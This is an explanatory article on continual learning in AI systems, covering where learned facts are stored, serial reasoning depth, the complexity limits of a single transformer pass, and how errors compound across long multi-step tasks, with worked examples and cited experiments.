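# Continual learning and whether AI systems can build new conclusions on their own earlier ones

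## What does it mean for an AI system to build new conclusions on old ones?

Continual learning is the ability of a system to keep improving from experience without losing the useful abilities it already has. People do this all their lives, and much of what they learn builds on what they already know. Algebra, for example, makes little sense to someone who cannot multiply. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly do not learn this way. A company trains a model, releases it, and leaves it unchanged until the next version replaces it. Users can still give the model new facts, and software around the model can store them. It is an open question whether this counts as learning, and whether such a system could build one discovery on another as scientists do. The answers affect forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or the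 pace of research about as much as the industrial revolution did.

### Where a new fact goes

Suppose a bookkeeper opens a chat with a model and types that her company's financial year now ends on 30 June.

What the model can already do with financial years depends on its weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's account from early 2026, these numbers start out random, and training gradually shifts them until the network produces useful output. After release they normally stay fixed, so nothing the bookkeeper types changes them. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that store their own skills, attributes this to the cost and complexity of constant updates. Transformer also mentions a safety reason: if every user's feedback changed the model, malicious users could easily corrupt it.

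Her sentence goes instead into the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens (word pieces). While the sentence is there, the model should base its answer on June if someone asks when the annual accounts fall due. If she also pastes in three journal entries in the company's house style, the model can write a fourth to match. Researchers call this in-context learning. The contents of the context window change the model's behaviour, but its weights stay the same. By early 2026, several models had context windows of one to two million tokens, but a model may not use everything in its window. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out that performance can depend heavily on where in a long input the relevant passage appears.

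When the bookkeeper starts a new chat the next morning, the context window is empty and the model no longer has the date. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes a similar case, in which someone who has written one paper with a model's help must put that paper back into the context before starting the follow-up.

A harness can prevent the loss. A harness is the software around a model that runs its actions, supplies its context and stores its notes and skills. It might save "financial year ends 30 June" to a file and insert that line at the start of each later chat. The date is then kept after the conversation ends, but it is stored outside the model, which has to process it as text again in each chat. The model won't have the date if the harness fails to save the line or to retrieve it when it is needed.

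The remaining place to store the date is the model's weights. A developer could write many example exchanges that use the date and fine-tune the model on them, which means training the already trained model further. The developer might adjust all the weights or only an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the main model stays fixed. If the training worked, the June date would affect the model's answers even when the context window was empty. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) stresses that nobody can easily edit, roll back or delete what has gone into weights. If the company returned to a December year-end, a note could be corrected in seconds, but the weights would need another round of training. Training on new material can also damage abilities the model had before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

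### Steps that need earlier steps

Drawing a series of conclusions from a fact is different from just holding the fact. Reasoning is serially dependent when each step depends on the result of an earlier one, so the steps can't be carried out at the same time. In the LessWrong post *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, Rafael Harth (2025) calls this sequential reasoning and describes it as a chain in which A leads to B, B to C, and C to D.

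His main example is a puzzle. Seven cards lie in a circle, each with a number on it. Four of them sit side by side, and each of these four has two neighbours with the same number. Each of the other three has neighbours with different numbers. What could the numbers be?

If the cards are numbered 1 to 7 around the circle, cards 2 to 5 can be the four with matching neighbours. Card 2 has matching neighbours, so card 1 matches card 3. The same argument for cards 3, 4 and 5 shows that card 2 matches card 4, card 3 matches card 5, and card 4 matches card 6. So cards 1, 3 and 5 agree, cards 2, 4 and 6 agree, and the first six cards can be 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. If card 7, which is between cards 6 and 1, has a third number such as 2, then cards 6, 7 and 1 have unequal neighbours and the puzzle is solved.

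Four people could have found the four matches at the same time, but the alternation could be found only after all four matches, and the choice for card 7 could be made only after the alternation was found. A language model can work through such a problem by taking in the question and writing A, then taking in the question and A and writing B, and so on. The intermediate text is its chain of thought. Harth accepts that in principle any sequential reasoning can proceed this way.

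He then tentatively suggests that the category has three types. Type A is any sequential reasoning, such as the card matches, or seeing that a knight move in chess is bad because it permits an immediate checkmate. Type B is sequential reasoning whose correctness nobody can easily verify. One example is a chess player without a computer engine who retreats a bishop so that it can later guard the square where mate threatens. Another is a person who decides to work on whatever problems they are shocked to find everyone else neglecting. Type C is the derivation of a new concept or category that helps people think about a problem. Harth's examples are "dietary fiber", which groups many different molecules together for the purposes of nutrition, and the distinction in AI safety between inner and outer alignment (roughly, whether a trained model pursues the objective it was trained on, and whether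 that objective was the right one).

B is part of A, and Harth thinks C is best seen as part of B, since a new label may help with a hard problem without anyone being able to prove that it does. It is less clear where C begins. Language models given the card puzzle labelled the cards "S" for same neighbours and "D" for different ones. This looks like inventing a category, but labelling the parts of a problem is common in training data, and Harth leaves open whether it counts. A concept can be new to a problem, to a model or to the world, so a claim that models can or cannot form new concepts is unclear unless its author specifies which.

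A commenter complained that the post lacked concrete tasks on which models would keep failing, and Harth agreed that more examples would have helped. He added that mathematics problems, and essentially all benchmarks, fall into his easiest category. If he is right, rising benchmark scores are evidence about dependent steps with checkable answers, but only weak evidence about judgement or new concepts. In February 2025 he thought models could do "a little bit" of type A, but that is no guide to later systems.

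### A derivation in one sitting and a concept learned over years

Another commenter's example illustrates building on old conclusions better than the cards do. A person learns addition, then multiplication, which relies on addition, then the distributive law, which relies on both, and then modular arithmetic.

Arithmetic shows how later results depend on earlier ones. Multiplication of whole numbers is repeated addition, so 3 × 4 is 4 + 4 + 4. The distributive law, a × (b + c) = a × b + a × c, cannot be stated without both operations. Modular arithmetic works with remainders, so modulo 5, 7 counts as 2 and 13 counts as 3. To find the remainder of 7 × 13, a student can multiply the remainders to get 6, then reduce it to 1. This shortcut works because the distributive law expands (5 + 2) × (10 + 3) into 50 + 15 + 20 + 6, where every term except the last is a multiple of 5, so only the 6 affects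 the remainder. The full product is 91, which is 1 more than a multiple of 5.

The cards and the arithmetic are both serially dependent, but they make very different demands. Someone solving the cards needs the matches for only a few minutes and can keep them on one sheet of paper, then throw it away. The student needs to remember multiplication for years, use it without deriving it again, and apply it to problems that neither she nor her teacher had in mind during the lesson. She also has to compress it through long practice, so that by the time she reaches remainders, "multiply" is a single step. Harth observes the same thing in research, where people are poor at long explicit chains of steps but can do work that implicitly uses hundreds or thousands of them, because those steps are "hidden" inside high-level concepts.

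With a language model, it is hard to separate the work it did itself from the work it inherited. Harth shows GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, proving a theorem in a few lines about abelian groups, which are number-like systems with an operation that behaves like addition. He estimates that the model inherited 99 per cent of the work through concepts in its training data, since the proof relies on advanced results that mathematicians had already established. The figure is rhetorical, but a short proof that uses deep concepts is no evidence that its writer could have built them.

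Dependency depth is a way to keep the inherited part out of the count. It is the number of steps in the longest sequence of new results in which each relies on the one before. Drawn in words, with each arrow meaning "is needed for":

- **The card puzzle:** what the solver already knows → the four matches → the alternation → the number on card 7. The solver obtains six new results, but four of them sit side by side, so the depth is 3.
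- **The arithmetic, for a child who can only count:** counting → addition → multiplication → the distributive law → modular arithmetic. The depth is 4.
- **The arithmetic, for a model trained on textbooks:** all four were there at the start. The depth is 0 until the model adds something of its own.

A thousand separate discoveries, each made directly from what was already known, would still have a depth of 1. One weakness of this measure is that a writer can split one step into five, so comparisons make sense only between chains broken down in similar detail. Depth also doesn't reflect how hard each step was.

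Harth doubts that a fixed model could get far with the years-long kind of building. Models reason by changing their activations, the temporary values a network computes as it processes text, while their weights stay fixed. He thinks this is probably not enough to take in a new concept properly unless the context window is very large. He considers this a detail, though, and thinks the deeper problem is whether models can do types B and C at all. Steven Byrnes, another writer on the forum, goes further in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), arguing that a model cannot acquire the ability to learn open-endedly by imitating people who have it.

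### An update rule for learning systems

To compare these possibilities it helps to write down what a learning system carries from one moment to the next. Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, do this as part of a benchmark that gives AI agents connected professional tasks. Their rule is:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and s is the stored state, meaning memories, skills and anything else the system retains outside the weights. The experience available at stage n is e, such as records of actions, their results and any feedback. The procedure U uses θ, s and e to update the weights, the stored state or both. If the weights stay fixed, the rule becomes U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′), and all learning has to happen in the stored state.

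| System | Weights (θ) | Stored state (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen chatbot without memory, after the chat ends | unchanged | unchanged |
| The same chatbot given more computation per answer | unchanged | unchanged, unless the harness saves the outcome |
| Agent that writes and revises notes | unchanged | changed |
| Model under fine-tuning | changed | may hold old examples for reuse in training |

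How to classify in-context learning depends on what n counts. When Zhao and colleagues follow an agent action by action, they include the current context window in its state, so each message from the bookkeeper changes s. If n counts conversations instead, that change is lost unless the harness carries something over. They also separate the agent's state from its environment. An entry the agent makes in the company's accounting software is part of the environment, while a summary of that entry in the agent's context is part of the agent's state.

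The rule supports building on earlier conclusions only if each update starts from the result of the last one. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, November 2026) describes an experiment in which Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues let a model with 27 billion weights edit some of them directly. The best edit raised its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. But each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The work has not been peer reviewed, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

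### Information kept and knowledge gained

Any change to the stored state satisfies the equation, even when a harness fills its files with useless information. Zhao and colleagues therefore add to their definition that updates should improve later performance while preserving useful earlier abilities. They note that persistent state lets an agent continue its earlier work but doesn't show that the agent has become more capable.

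To build on its earlier conclusions, a system has to gain knowledge, which means being able to use what it has stored, together with its existing abilities, on other problems rather than only repeat it. The bookkeeper can test whether the system has kept a piece of information by asking when the financial year ends. To test whether it has gained knowledge, she might ask for a staff calendar without mentioning the date and see whether the year-end stock count lands near the end of June. To test this across many tasks, Zhao and colleagues suggest running the same agent with its stored knowledge reset before each task, holding everything else constant, and measuring how much worse it does than without the resets.

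Knowledge in the fuller sense also makes further learning easier. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* gives the example of a mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts. She learns the next one faster (forward transfer), and learning it may improve her understanding of the earlier ones (backward transfer). Perfect retention alone, such as a filing cabinet has, doesn't provide this kind of cumulative learning. The essay describes it as the weakest part of continual learning in current language models.

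### Whether notes count as learning

Writers disagree about whether a frozen model with good notes is a continual learner. Transformer argues that it is not, because learning happens when a model updates its weights, and compares a chatbot with stored notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and reads clues tattooed on his body. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) takes the same view, citing Voyager, an agent that stores skills as program code but relies on the same frozen model to combine them in new ways.

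On the other side, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, describe a frozen model as learning continually once an external memory distils its past episodes into rules the model can look up. All three work at The Memory Company, so they may have an interest in the answer, but one of their findings supports this view. Two different models each did better with the rules the other had accumulated than with no memory at all, so the improvement was in the rules. *Memento-Skills* likewise treats a growing skill library as learning, because a system with a different memory behaves differently even when its model is the same.

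Some papers take intermediate views. *Position: Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026) calls for combining in-context learning with learning in the weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes that an agent should first test and summarise its experience in external storage, and that only patterns it has verified repeatedly should then go into the weights. Moving recent, separately stored experience into lasting knowledge is called consolidation, a term from the study of human memory.

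The two camps agree that the weights are identical from one session to the next and that the behaviour can still differ. They disagree about how far such differences in behaviour can make up for fixed weights, and in particular whether a fixed model can use notes about ideas that its training never prepared it for. Restricting "learning" to changes in the weights would settle that question by definition. Under the broader usage, in which continual learning may change the weights, the stored notes or both, the question can be tested by experiment.

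## Why does a larger model not replace a longer chain of reasoning?

AI companies have improved their models mostly by scaling: more parameters, more training data, more training compute, and lately more computation when the model is used. Most kinds of scaling add far more to the size of a computation (the total number of operations) than to its length (the number of steps that must happen one after another). A thousand additions can take one step if a thousand people each do one at the same time, or a thousand steps if each sum depends on the one before. If scaling alone let a model reason to any depth, a system would have less need to keep its earlier conclusions, because it could derive them again whenever it needed them.

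### Following a list of pointers

Suppose there are eight boxes, each holding a slip with the number of another box.

| Box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on the slip | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

If you start at box 1 and follow the slips four times, you go to box 5, then 3, then 8, then 2, so the answer is 2. A helper can't do the third look-up until the second is done, because nobody knows which box to open before then.

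A partial way around this is to put a helper at every box and have each one work out where two moves lead. Two moves lead from box 1 to box 3, and another two lead from box 3 to box 2. Combining those findings shows that four moves lead from box 1 to box 2, after only two rounds of work. A third round gives the result of eight moves, and ten rounds give the result of 1,024. This requires a helper at every box, most of whom do work that is never used. The number of rounds also still grows with the length of the walk, though slowly, which matters for a machine with a fixed number of rounds.

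### One forward pass

The transformer, the network design behind almost all large language models, is such a machine. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes its parts. An input layer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token and its position. Each later layer has an attention step and a feed-forward step. In the attention step, every position scores itself and the positions before it for relevance, then takes in a weighted average of what they hold. In the feed-forward step, a small network transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into the next token. This whole process is called a forward pass.

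A chip can handle all positions within a layer at once, but each layer needs the previous layer's output. A model with 40 layers therefore has 40 rounds to combine information, whether the prompt is a sentence or a book. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, describe a longer input as making the computation wider but no deeper.

In the Gemma 3 family of open models, the maximum possible depth of computation grows much more slowly than the number of parameters. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) calculates upper bounds on the longest sequence of elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, that one forward pass can contain. The bound is 4,490 for the model with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion, so a model with 27 times the parameters has a bound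 only about 2.6 times as high. The bound rises in proportion to the number of layers but only with the logarithm of the vector length. Doubling the input length adds 20 operations to the largest model's bound. These operations are much smaller than a step of reasoning, and a trained model may use far fewer of them in sequence than the bound permits.

The kinds of scaling then compare as follows.

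| What grows | What it adds | Extra sequential steps per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Width (longer vectors, more attention heads) | more work at once within each layer | almost none |
| Layers | more rounds in each forward pass | some, but the number is fixed once the model is built |
| Training data | more known facts, methods and shortcuts | none |
| Parallel samples | more attempts at the same question | only the final vote or selection |
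| Longer chain of thought | one more forward pass per token | yes, for as long as the model keeps writing |

A longer chain of thought differs from the rest because the model can extend it to suit the problem. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so the first layer can use a result from the last. Other designs can feed results back without text. A recurrent network passes an internal state from one token to the next, and some experimental models feed back a vector in place of a word. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worry that such designs would allow long reasoning that people could not read.

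### The class TC0

Complexity theory makes the limit on a single pass precise. A Boolean circuit is a network of logic gates without loops, and its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal has to pass through one after another. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve under these conditions:

- The depth stays the same however long the input is.
- The number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length n, such as n² or n³.
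- The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, and each can take any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, which makes counting possible in very few steps.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can solve only problems in TC0 when it answers in one pass. Limited precision here means that each number inside the network has a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. That is enough to label every position in the input, since 20 bits can distinguish about a million positions. In outline, such proofs replace each operation in a layer with a small circuit of constant depth and then stack the circuits, so a fixed number of layers gives a fixed total depth. The circuits need majority gates because attention has to average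 over the whole input.

Some problems that ordinary computers solve quickly, such as finding the unknowns in an arbitrary system of linear equations, are probably outside TC0. If solving linear systems is outside TC0, no transformer of fixed depth can solve every such system in one pass, whatever its width or training. This is still conditional because nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Kolaitis and Sengupta list whether the two classes differ as an open question, although most specialists expect that they do.

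Merrill and Sabharwal add that their result concerns exact solutions and inputs that are "large enough", so a real model may handle short cases easily. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) examined a related theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu, which needs no unproven assumption, and calculated how long a prompt would have to be for the theorem to guarantee failure in three open models. For the most favourable of them, the prompt would need about 10^(10^34.4) tokens, far more than anyone will ever write. The theorems identify a real constraint, but experiments have to show where it starts to matter.

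### What written steps add

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that when a model may write t tokens before it answers, the effect on the limit depends on how t grows with the input length n.

A logarithmic number of reasoning steps, about 10 for an input of 1,000 tokens, adds very little to what a transformer can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer limited to that many steps stays within L, the class of problems solvable with a tiny working memory. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a tighter result that keeps it within TC0.

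A transformer can simulate any finite-state machine if it takes a number of steps proportional to the input length n. A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and updates which of a fixed set of states it is in, as a turnstile switches between locked and unlocked. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token of the chain records one step of the machine. To find the symbol now under the machine's head, the transformer adds up the recorded movements to work out where the head is, looks back to the last time it was there, and reads what the machine wrote. A computation of t steps needs t written tokens and no additional layers.

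For the boxes, the model writes 5, then 3, then 8, then 2, with one look-up in each pass. A walk of a thousand moves takes a thousand passes through the same network. The construction assumes, among other things, an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered normalisation step. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also expect that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would often take too much computation.

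### Small networks at their limit

He and colleagues tested the limit on a controlled task. The network receives a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations and has to name the final orientation. Without a chain of thought, small transformers could follow about 8 rotations with 2 layers, about 30 with 4 layers, and about 110 with 8 layers. They failed on longer series, even though the training data included the correct orientation after every rotation.

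Networks that wrote down each intermediate orientation were right at every length tested, up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, no better than guessing. Filler gives the network more positions to compute on in parallel, but it doesn't carry results from one pass to the next.

Two other findings show that training can fall far short of what a network could do. On an easier family of rotations, one forward pass could in theory give the right answer every time, but the trained networks reached only 25 per cent accuracy on the longest inputs. Networks trained to write fewer orientations than there were rotations did no better than chance. Limited depth is unlikely to fully explain the second failure, because a 4-layer network can combine many rotations in a single pass. Training probably failed to find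 a method that the network could have used.

The results for larger models are less clear. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, attempted a written version of the task. It named the right orientation for 62 per cent of sequences of four rotations with its full chain of reasoning, and for at most 3 per cent without it. But it did equally badly without a chain on the easier rotations, so that failure is not clear evidence of a depth limit. On sequences of more than eight rotations, it scored at most 7.5 per cent even with its chain, so being able to write out steps did not guarantee that they were correct.

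### Does a bigger model catch up?

Kurtulush's data allow a direct comparison between model size and written reasoning. He tested three models on school and competition mathematics, both with room to reason in writing and with a tight output limit that forced them to answer almost immediately.

| Model | Primary-school problems (GSM8K): direct | with chain | Competition problems (MATH): direct | with chain |
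|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion parameters | 23.1% | 91.1% | 16.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen-2.5, 32 billion parameters | 39.9% | 93.8% | 31.9% | 87.3% |

The larger model was clearly better at answering directly, but it still scored about 50 points below the smaller model using a chain of reasoning. On MMLU and ARC, two multiple-choice benchmarks that mostly test knowledge, written reasoning added between 0 and 4.6 points across all three models. On a programming test, it lowered the smaller Qwen model's score by nearly 29 points.

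This single-author study tested small open models from one generation, and they may have seen some of the questions in training. Still, He and colleagues found a similar pattern when they erased the chains of four reasoning models on 500 competition problems. Without the chains, the models solved 13 to 33 per cent of the problems in one pass, and the largest did best. They solved another 52 to 60 per cent only with the chain, and this share stayed roughly constant as the models grew.

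### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) generalize this idea in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. They argue that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and simulating physical systems, requires more sequential computation, not just more parallel computation.

Their definition of an inherently serial problem requires more than being outside TC0. They call a problem parallel if polynomial-size circuits can solve it with depth that grows no faster than some power of log n, and inherently serial otherwise. The box problem is parallel by this definition because the helpers finish in a logarithmic number of rounds. So following pointers illustrates the limit of a fixed number of layers, but it is not inherently serial.

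Rule 110, a cellular automaton, is an example of a computation that seems to need many steps in sequence. It starts with a row of cells, each on or off, and eight simple rules determine each cell in the next row from the three cells above it. Apparently, no general method for predicting a cell in the thousandth row is much faster than working through the rows in turn. Complexity theorists have shown that this problem is P-complete, so a fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem in P. Liu and colleagues extend the point to colliding particles, since an arrangement of billiard balls can simulate any computer. A wide enough network could in principle make up for missing depth, but the width may have to grow exponentially.

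The evidence is suggestive and uneven in quality. In one cited experiment, a network with 8 layers of width 256 controlled a simulated humanoid body better than one with 4 layers of width 4,096. Another cited example is programs for the board game Hex, which play better when they search more positions before moving, although a bigger search adds total computation as well as sequential steps. The most relevant comparison for language models held the number of tokens equal and found that one longer chain beat a majority vote among several shorter ones on four mathematics benchmarks. On a set of doctoral-level science questions, the gains from voting levelled off, while longer chains continued to help until the context window ran out.

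Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their classification covers the worst case, so most instances in practice may have shortcuts, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. They also class mathematical question answering as inherently serial, partly because GSM8K problems have the form of an arithmetic circuit. But Kurtulush notes that those problems take only 2 to 8 steps. A classification based on how difficulty grows as problems get arbitrarily large can't establish that an 8-step problem is beyond a network with dozens of layers. The evidence that written steps help on such problems comes from the measurements above.

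Companies have also preferred width for a practical reason. Training at large scale is affordable because chips can process many tokens at once. Merrill and Sabharwal tentatively suggest that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) states that a strictly sequential model leaves much of today's hardware idle, and that engineers can do little about how its running time grows with the length of the sequence.

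### Many copies working on one project

A company with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a model at the same time. Could they make up for the length of a chain? Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for machines with many processors, gives an upper limit. Let s be the share of a project that has to happen in sequence, measured by the time one worker would need, and let N copies divide the rest perfectly:

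speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a research project would take one copy 100 days and 20 per cent of the work is serial, four copies need 20 days for the serial part and 80/4 = 20 days for the rest, so they finish in 40 days, 2.5 times as fast. A hundred copies need 20.8 days, 4.8 times as fast. A million copies still need slightly more than 20 days. As N grows, the second term in the formula approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s, so with s = 0.2 no number of copies gives a speed-up of more than 5 times.

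Dependencies between results set the same kind of minimum on the time a project takes. If a project consists of 100 results that take a day each, and the longest chain in which each result depends on the one before has 20 results, the project will take at least 20 days, however many people work on it.

The formula overstates the gain from adding copies because it leaves out the time they spend coordinating and duplicating work. In other ways it understates what a company could do. Running each copy ten times as fast also shortens the serial part, except for time spent waiting on a physical experiment or a training run. Copies can also guess the possible results of a slow step, start the next step from each guess, and keep the branch that proves right, which lowers s. And a million copies could work on thousands of separate projects, which would raise total output far more than fivefold even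 though no single project would finish more than five times as soon.

### What scaling does for the length of a chain

A proponent of scaling could accept all of this and still argue that larger models indirectly allow longer chains of reasoning. A model that makes fewer mistakes per step can take more steps before an error ruins the result. A larger model can also do more reasoning in a single pass, as the scores for direct answers show, so each written step can accomplish more.

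More training data can greatly reduce the number of sequential steps a problem requires, although it doesn't increase the number the model can perform. For example, a model that has learned modular arithmetic from human text can skip the steps that a child who can only count would need.

This reply is strong for problems that resemble ones people have already solved, which include much useful work. It is weakest for problems like the boxes, where the slips are arbitrary and no concept predicts where the next one leads. New research falls in between. Nature is more regular than a shuffled set of slips, but if the helpful concept does not exist yet, it cannot be in the training data, and someone has to work through the steps that lead to it.

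Even the result of a very long chain of reasoning is lost when the task ends, unless the system stores it. Storing it can save a lot of work, because reading a conclusion takes much less work than deriving it. For example, a system might receive one task a day for 30 days, with each answer one step beyond the previous day's. It would need 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 steps if it started from the beginning every time, but only 30 if it stored each answer and continued from there.

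## How long a chain can current models follow in one task?

A system that continues from yesterday's answer saves work but also carries over any mistakes in that answer. In the 30-day example, the last answer is reliable only if all 30 steps were right. A model can get further before an error spoils the result if it makes fewer errors per step or if something catches them.

### How errors compound

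Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, errors at different steps are independent, and one error ruins the result. Two steps both succeed with probability p × p, and n steps with probability pⁿ. To find the length at which a share s of runs is still free of errors, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms:

n × ln(p) = ln(s), so n = ln(s) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

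| Accuracy per step | Length that half of runs survive | Length that 80 per cent of runs survive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When the error rate per step is small, the number of steps that half of runs complete without an error is close to 0.69 divided by that rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. A rise in accuracy from 99 to 99.5 per cent adds only half a point on a benchmark of single questions, but it takes the model from 69 steps to 138. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the same formula and conclude that task length can keep doubling while the gains in accuracy per step shrink. Going from 32 steps to 64 takes about one extra percentage point of accuracy per step, and going from 64 to 128 takes about half a point.

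Real errors often bunch together rather than occurring independently. If half of all runs have no errors and the other half err on 2 per cent of steps, the average error rate is still 1 per cent. But 62 per cent of runs complete 69 steps without an error, and that share never falls below half, however long the task is.

A run can also survive an error if the system catches and corrects it. Suppose a check catches 90 per cent of errors and the system redoes those steps correctly. A model that errs once in 100 steps then leaves one uncaught error in 1,000, and the length that half of runs survive rises from 69 steps to 693. A second check would raise it to about 6,900 if it caught 90 per cent of the errors the first one missed. But when a model checks its own work, the misunderstanding that caused an error may also cause the check to miss it.

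### Carrying out a given plan

To separate planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out), Sinha and colleagues designed a task that supplies the plan and all the necessary knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn it gets one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the total should be 12 after "apple" and −18 after "chair".

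In the first experiment, seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters received one word per turn and had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. By the formula, that means an accuracy of at most about 95.5 per cent per turn, so the model must have become less accurate as the task went on. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, even though the smaller ones could do a single step.

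To find out why accuracy dropped, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers in the context window and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, but smaller models still did worse than at the start, which suggests that the length of the context affected them. Adding wrong answers to the history lowered accuracy further, even in the largest models, and accuracy fell more as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a history full of errors with more errors.

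Self-conditioning can't cause the first error in a run, because the history contains no errors yet. It matters when a task tolerates some errors or when a harness repairs the result but leaves the bad answers in the context. Removing old turns from the context helped, though this is easy only in a task like the running total, where the model needs only the latest sum. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers worked less well, because rechecking used up the context window and introduced new errors.

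Reasoning models largely avoided the problem. Developers train these models to write a long chain of thought before they reply, mostly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may be why the wrong ones did not lower their accuracy.

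The last experiment gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could sum with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models of the time, could not sum more than six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 words, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Assuming that any single error makes the sum wrong, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps.

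These models date from 2025, and the results overstate the depth of their reasoning, because a list of numbers can in principle be added in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, where the depth needed probably does grow with the length of the list. No model could multiply even two matrices without a chain of thought, but reasoning again made much longer products possible. The researchers also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks with more realistic tasks and judged that 20 to 48 per cent of them resembled self-conditioning, though such judgements are subjective.

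### A million moves without an error

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with D disks has 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed almost completely with more.

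Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that is not a reasoning model. They combined three methods:

- **Decomposition.** Each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the new position, which go into the prompt for the following call. No call contains the long history in which errors could build up.
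- **Voting.** The system asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer once it is three votes ahead of every other answer.
- **Discarding suspect outputs.** The system throws away any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again.

The effect of voting follows from a simple formula. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, a required lead of k votes makes the accepted answer right with probability

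1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, about what GPT-4.1 mini achieved with short responses, a single run of a million moves has practically no chance of finishing without an error. Requiring the chosen answer at each step to lead by two votes raises that chance to about 35 per cent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

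The formula assumes that errors are independent, but a few moves were much harder for the model than the rest, for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding very long or badly formatted responses helped most with these moves. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, and badly formatted ones also tended to come from confused reasoning. Without this filter, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves.

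The run tests reliability, because the procedure was known before it started. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy in every prompt to separate execution from what they call insight, and they leave insight mostly to later work. Each move also applies the same rule. For example, the smallest disk moves on every odd-numbered turn, and a short calculation gives any later move without using the earlier ones. The system solved the puzzle after a million moves, but it produced no new concept or method that would help with another puzzle.

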